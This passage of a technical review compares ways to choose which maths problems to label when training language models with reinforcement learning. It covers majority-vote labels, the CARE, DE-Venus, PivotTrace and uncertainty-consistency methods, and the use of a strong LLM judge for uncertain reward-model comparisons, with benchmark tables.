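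The gap can differ greatly from the entropy of the answers. The following cases, calculated from the definitions, all have eight answers.

| Answers | Correct answer | Entropy (bits) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five A, three B | A | 0.95 | 0 |
| Five A, three B | B | 0.95 | 5.66 |
| All different | One that the vote did not pick | 3 | 4.28 |
| All different | None of them | 3 | 2.83 |
| All A | B | 0 | 0 |

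Entropy cannot distinguish the first two cases, although the vote is harmless in one and produces exactly the opposite of the correct update in the other. It is highest when all eight answers differ, where the gap is smaller. In the last case, buying the correct answer would achieve nothing, because GRPO can't correct a mistake that the model makes in every attempt. All eight attempts would get a reward of 0, so every advantage would be zero.

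### Two classifiers that predict the gap

Calculating the gap requires the correct answer, so an agent has to predict the gap before deciding whether to buy a label. Wang and colleagues' method, CARE, uses two small classifiers. Their inputs include the language model's internal state, the lengths of its answers and how the answers are split.

The first classifier estimates the probability that the vote is correct. CARE keeps the vote as the label for the problems with the highest probabilities, and multiplies their advantages by the probability so that doubtful votes count for less.

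For each remaining problem, the second classifier predicts how many of the other answers are correct if the vote is wrong. That number determines the gap. If five answers agree on A, the gap is 2.83 when none of the other three is correct and 5.66 when all three are. If the classifier assigns equal probability to these two cases and none to any other, the expected gap is 4.24. CARE buys the answers to the problems with the highest expected gaps and drops the rest from that update. For the two larger models in the main tests, 16 problems in a batch of 64 have a trusted vote, about 13 have a bought answer, and CARE drops about 35.

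Both classifiers learn from the answers that CARE buys. After a warm-up period, CARE never buys the answer to a problem whose vote it trusts. It therefore gets little evidence about its most confident mistakes, like the overconfident reward models in key-lock. Checking a few trusted votes at random would provide more.

### Results with a fifth of the answers

Wang and colleagues trained three sizes of the Qwen3 model on about 17,000 maths problems and tested them on six sets of competition problems and similar questions. Under each query rule, they could obtain the answers to 20% of the problems. All the rules except CARE used majority votes for the other 80%. The table gives average scores in per cent.

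| Rule | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Random querying | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| Highest entropy | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| Least probable answers | 22.2 | 32.7 | 36.2 |
| Largest true gap | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| Full feedback | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

CARE scored within about a point of full feedback on the smallest and largest models. Training with CARE took 8% longer than with random querying. Entropy beat random querying only on the largest model. The scores have no measure of variation between runs, so differences of less than a point mean little.

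On logic puzzles, the results for entropy and random querying were even less consistent. With the middle-sized model, entropy scored 12.8 and random querying 29.6, but with the largest model, entropy scored 29.8 and random querying 10.5. CARE scored 85.3 and 91.0 with these two models, respectively.

### Why the true gap barely helped the smallest model

Selecting by the true gap requires knowing every correct answer, so it is not usable in practice, but it serves as a reference for how good a selection rule could be. On the smallest model, it still scored slightly below random querying, and below using votes alone.

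One reason is that the rule can replace only a fifth of the labels. Suppose a small model's vote is wrong on 60% of the problems and a large model's on 35%. If every query replaces a wrong vote, 40% of the small model's labels are still wrong, compared with 15% of the large model's. Training on the remaining wrong votes can reinforce those errors and spread them to other problems. There was also less to gain on the smallest model, where full feedback beat votes alone by only 3.5 points, compared with 8 or 9 on the others.

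Wang and colleagues also tested the simpler rules by training the model only on the 20% of problems with bought answers. Random querying, entropy, answer probability and the true gap all did better without the unqueried problems. A poor score in the main table can therefore come from the votes rather than the choice of queries.

CARE differs from random querying both in which problems it queries and in how it handles the rest, so its lead, which ranges from 2.8 to 8.1 points, does not measure the effect of the query rule alone. In an extreme case, on the logic puzzles with the smallest model, Wang and colleagues set CARE to use no votes, so it trained only on bought answers. It scored 21.0, level with full feedback, while random querying combined with votes scored 6.4. Some of that difference would probably disappear if the random agent dropped its votes too.

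A fairer test keeps the first classifier and replaces the second with a random choice. This lowered CARE's scores on the maths problems, which suggests that predicting the gap helps. Wang and colleagues plot the drop but do not state its size.

*DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes a test that varies only the treatment of unlabelled examples. DE-Venus is a software framework that combines methods for choosing labels, constructing free ones and filtering out unreliable ones. In one business application, a model had to predict a loan applicant's credit range, using 500 labelled examples and 1,000 unlabelled ones. Adding majority votes for all the unlabelled examples lowered the score to 97, relative to a score of 100 with the labelled examples alone.

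Two methods that kept only the more reliable votes reached 111 and 114. The first checks whether support for a vote grows during training as it does on labelled examples. The second compares the model's internal representations of its answers with those of answers known to be right or wrong. All four scores used the same 500 labels, so a query rule can't explain the differences between them.

Filtering also worked well on maths problems. With labels for 10% of the problems, the second method scored 47.9, compared with 46.7 for full feedback. Neither method includes a rule for choosing which examples to label, so both could in principle work with any such rule.

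### Choosing labels before training starts

*DE-Venus* also includes the query rule from *Smart Picks in the Dark*, which gives a cleaner comparison of ways to choose. Each rule picked 29.3% of about 14,000 maths problems for labelling before training began, and majority votes labelled the rest. The average scores on similar problems were:

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 46.3 |
| Least agreement among answers | 47.0 |
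| Highest entropy | 47.6 |
| PivotTrace | 48.9 |
| Full feedback | 49.2 |

Entropy here measures how undecided the model is about each next word, not how split its final answers are. Selecting problems by entropy gained 1.3 points over random selection, but entropy was unreliable at the high end, where it mattered most. The model solved the fifth of the problems with the highest entropy more often than it solved the next fifth.

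*Smart Picks in the Dark* proposes PivotTrace, a rule that counts how often the model abandons one line of reasoning for another. Later reasoning steps keep referring back to these switches, which therefore appear as peaks in the network's attention weights. Votes on the problems PivotTrace picked were mostly less than 20% accurate, compared with 30% to 60% for the other rules, so more of its queries replaced wrong votes. Labelling the 4,136 problems it picked worked better than labelling 8,272 random ones, which scored 47.7.

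PivotTrace also labels 100 problems spread across the range of pivot counts to find which counts go with low accuracy. The model has usually already mastered problems with few pivots, so PivotTrace drops them. This raised its score to 49.5, slightly above the score with full feedback. Dropping the same number of problems from random selection hardly changed its score, which was 46.4.

### Uncertainty that matches the mistakes

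Yi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn More with Less*, argue that uncertainty is useful only when it matches the model's errors. If the model gave a correct answer a low probability, training pushes that probability up a long way, which can make the updates large and unstable. Yi and colleagues therefore prefer problems on which the model is confident when right and unsure when wrong.

They measure uncertainty by perplexity, which is higher when the model gives its own words lower probabilities. With K answers to a problem, K₁ of them correct and K₀ wrong, the uncertainty consistency of the problem is

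r = ((U₁ − U₀) / s) · √(K₁K₀ / K²)

where U₁ and U₀ are the average perplexities of the correct and wrong answers, and s is the standard deviation of all K perplexities. Suppose two correct answers have perplexities of 1.2 and 1.4, and two wrong ones have 1.8 and 2.0. Then r = (−0.6 / 0.316) × 0.5 = −0.95. If the first two answers were the wrong ones, r would be +0.95. The method selects problems with the most negative values.

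The table gives the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on one maths dataset after training on 30% of the problems. In the first column of scores, each rule chose its problems once, before training. In the second, it chose 30% of every batch, using the current model.

| Rule | Chosen before training | Chosen in each batch |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.8 | 68.2 |
| Highest perplexity | 71.0 | 72.1 |
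| Highest entropy | 70.3 | 71.8 |
| Uncertainty consistency | 72.1 | 72.9 |
| All problems | 73.2 | 73.2 |

When the ordinary uncertainty rules chose before training, they did no better than random selection, and results were similar for two other models and a second dataset. Perplexity and entropy beat random selection in all six combinations of model and dataset when the rules chose from each batch instead. One likely reason for the difference is that an estimate made before training goes out of date as the model learns.

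The lead also reflects a weaker random baseline. If an agent selects 30% of each batch of 256 problems, it updates on only 77 at a time, whereas an agent that chose its problems in advance still updates on full batches. Many randomly chosen problems are so easy that all the model's answers are correct, so they contribute nothing to the update. Uncertainty rules avoid some of these problems, which matters more when the batch is small.

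Uncertainty consistency cannot save labels in its current form. Its formula separates correct answers from wrong ones, so the agent needs the correct answer to every problem it considers. The batch version uses a different formula, based on advantages and perplexity, but has the same requirement. The method instead reduces the computing needed for updates. Perplexity and entropy need no correct answers, so an agent could use them to decide which answers to buy. However, selecting 30% of each batch could require labels for up to about half of the dataset, because the rule makes 3,840 selections from 7,500 problems over the 50 training steps.

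### Calling a stronger judge

Many tasks have no checkable answer, but a developer can still choose between a cheap label and an expensive one. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a fast reward model for most comparisons and DeepSeek-R1, a large model that reasons before giving its verdict, for the rest.

Their reward model reads a request with two answers and predicts the difference in reward. It converts its internal description of the pair into a list of features φ and calculates its uncertainty as

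u = √(1 + λ φᵀSφ)

where λ is a constant and φᵀSφ is nearly the same measure as in Zhang and colleagues' labelling method. Here each training pair has a weight of p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that the first answer wins. With one feature equal to 1, and the constants set to 1, u is 1.41 before any training. After 36 training pairs with p = 0.5, it falls to 1.05. A technique called spectral normalisation limits how far the network's layers can distort distances, to help keep unfamiliar pairs distinct from familiar ones.

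This measures epistemic uncertainty, so familiar pairs on which people are evenly split don't go to the judge, which couldn't settle them anyway.

They compared this rule with the same number of random calls on two standard tests of reward models. The table shows how often the combined system picked the better answer.

| Test | Pairs sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
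| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

The reward model alone scored 87.3% on RewardBench and 68.0% on RM-Bench, and the judge alone scored 92.3% and 88.1%. Calling the judge on uncertain pairs worked better than calling it on random pairs at every budget. But on RewardBench's safety questions, where the judge was only slightly more accurate than the reward model, random calls scored 91.6% at the largest budget and uncertainty-based calls scored 90.0%.

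The judge takes longer on uncertain pairs, so the same number of calls takes more time under the uncertainty rule than under random selection. On RewardBench, sending the judge the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs took 540 seconds, almost exactly as long as sending it a random 42.5%. The uncertainty rule was still more accurate, at 90.6% against 89.1%. The reward model handled all the other pairs under both rules, so the difference comes from which pairs went to the judge.

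The benefit was smaller when Xu and colleagues used the system to train a chatbot. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, the chatbot's win rate was 28.1% without the judge. With about 18% of the pairs sent to the judge, it was 29.8% with the uncertainty rule and 28.5% with random calls. At the smallest budget, the win rate with random calls was 26.5%, lower than without the judge, which suggests that differences of a point or two could be chance. On another test, MT-Bench, random calls scored slightly higher than the uncertainty rule at that budget, 7.71 out of 10 compared with 7.65.

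The judge's verdicts directly update the chatbot but not the reward model. The reward model therefore remains just as uncertain about the same kinds of pairs, and such pairs keep being sent to the judge. Xu and colleagues suggest retraining the reward model on the verdicts, which could reduce calls to the judge as training continues, but they did not test this.
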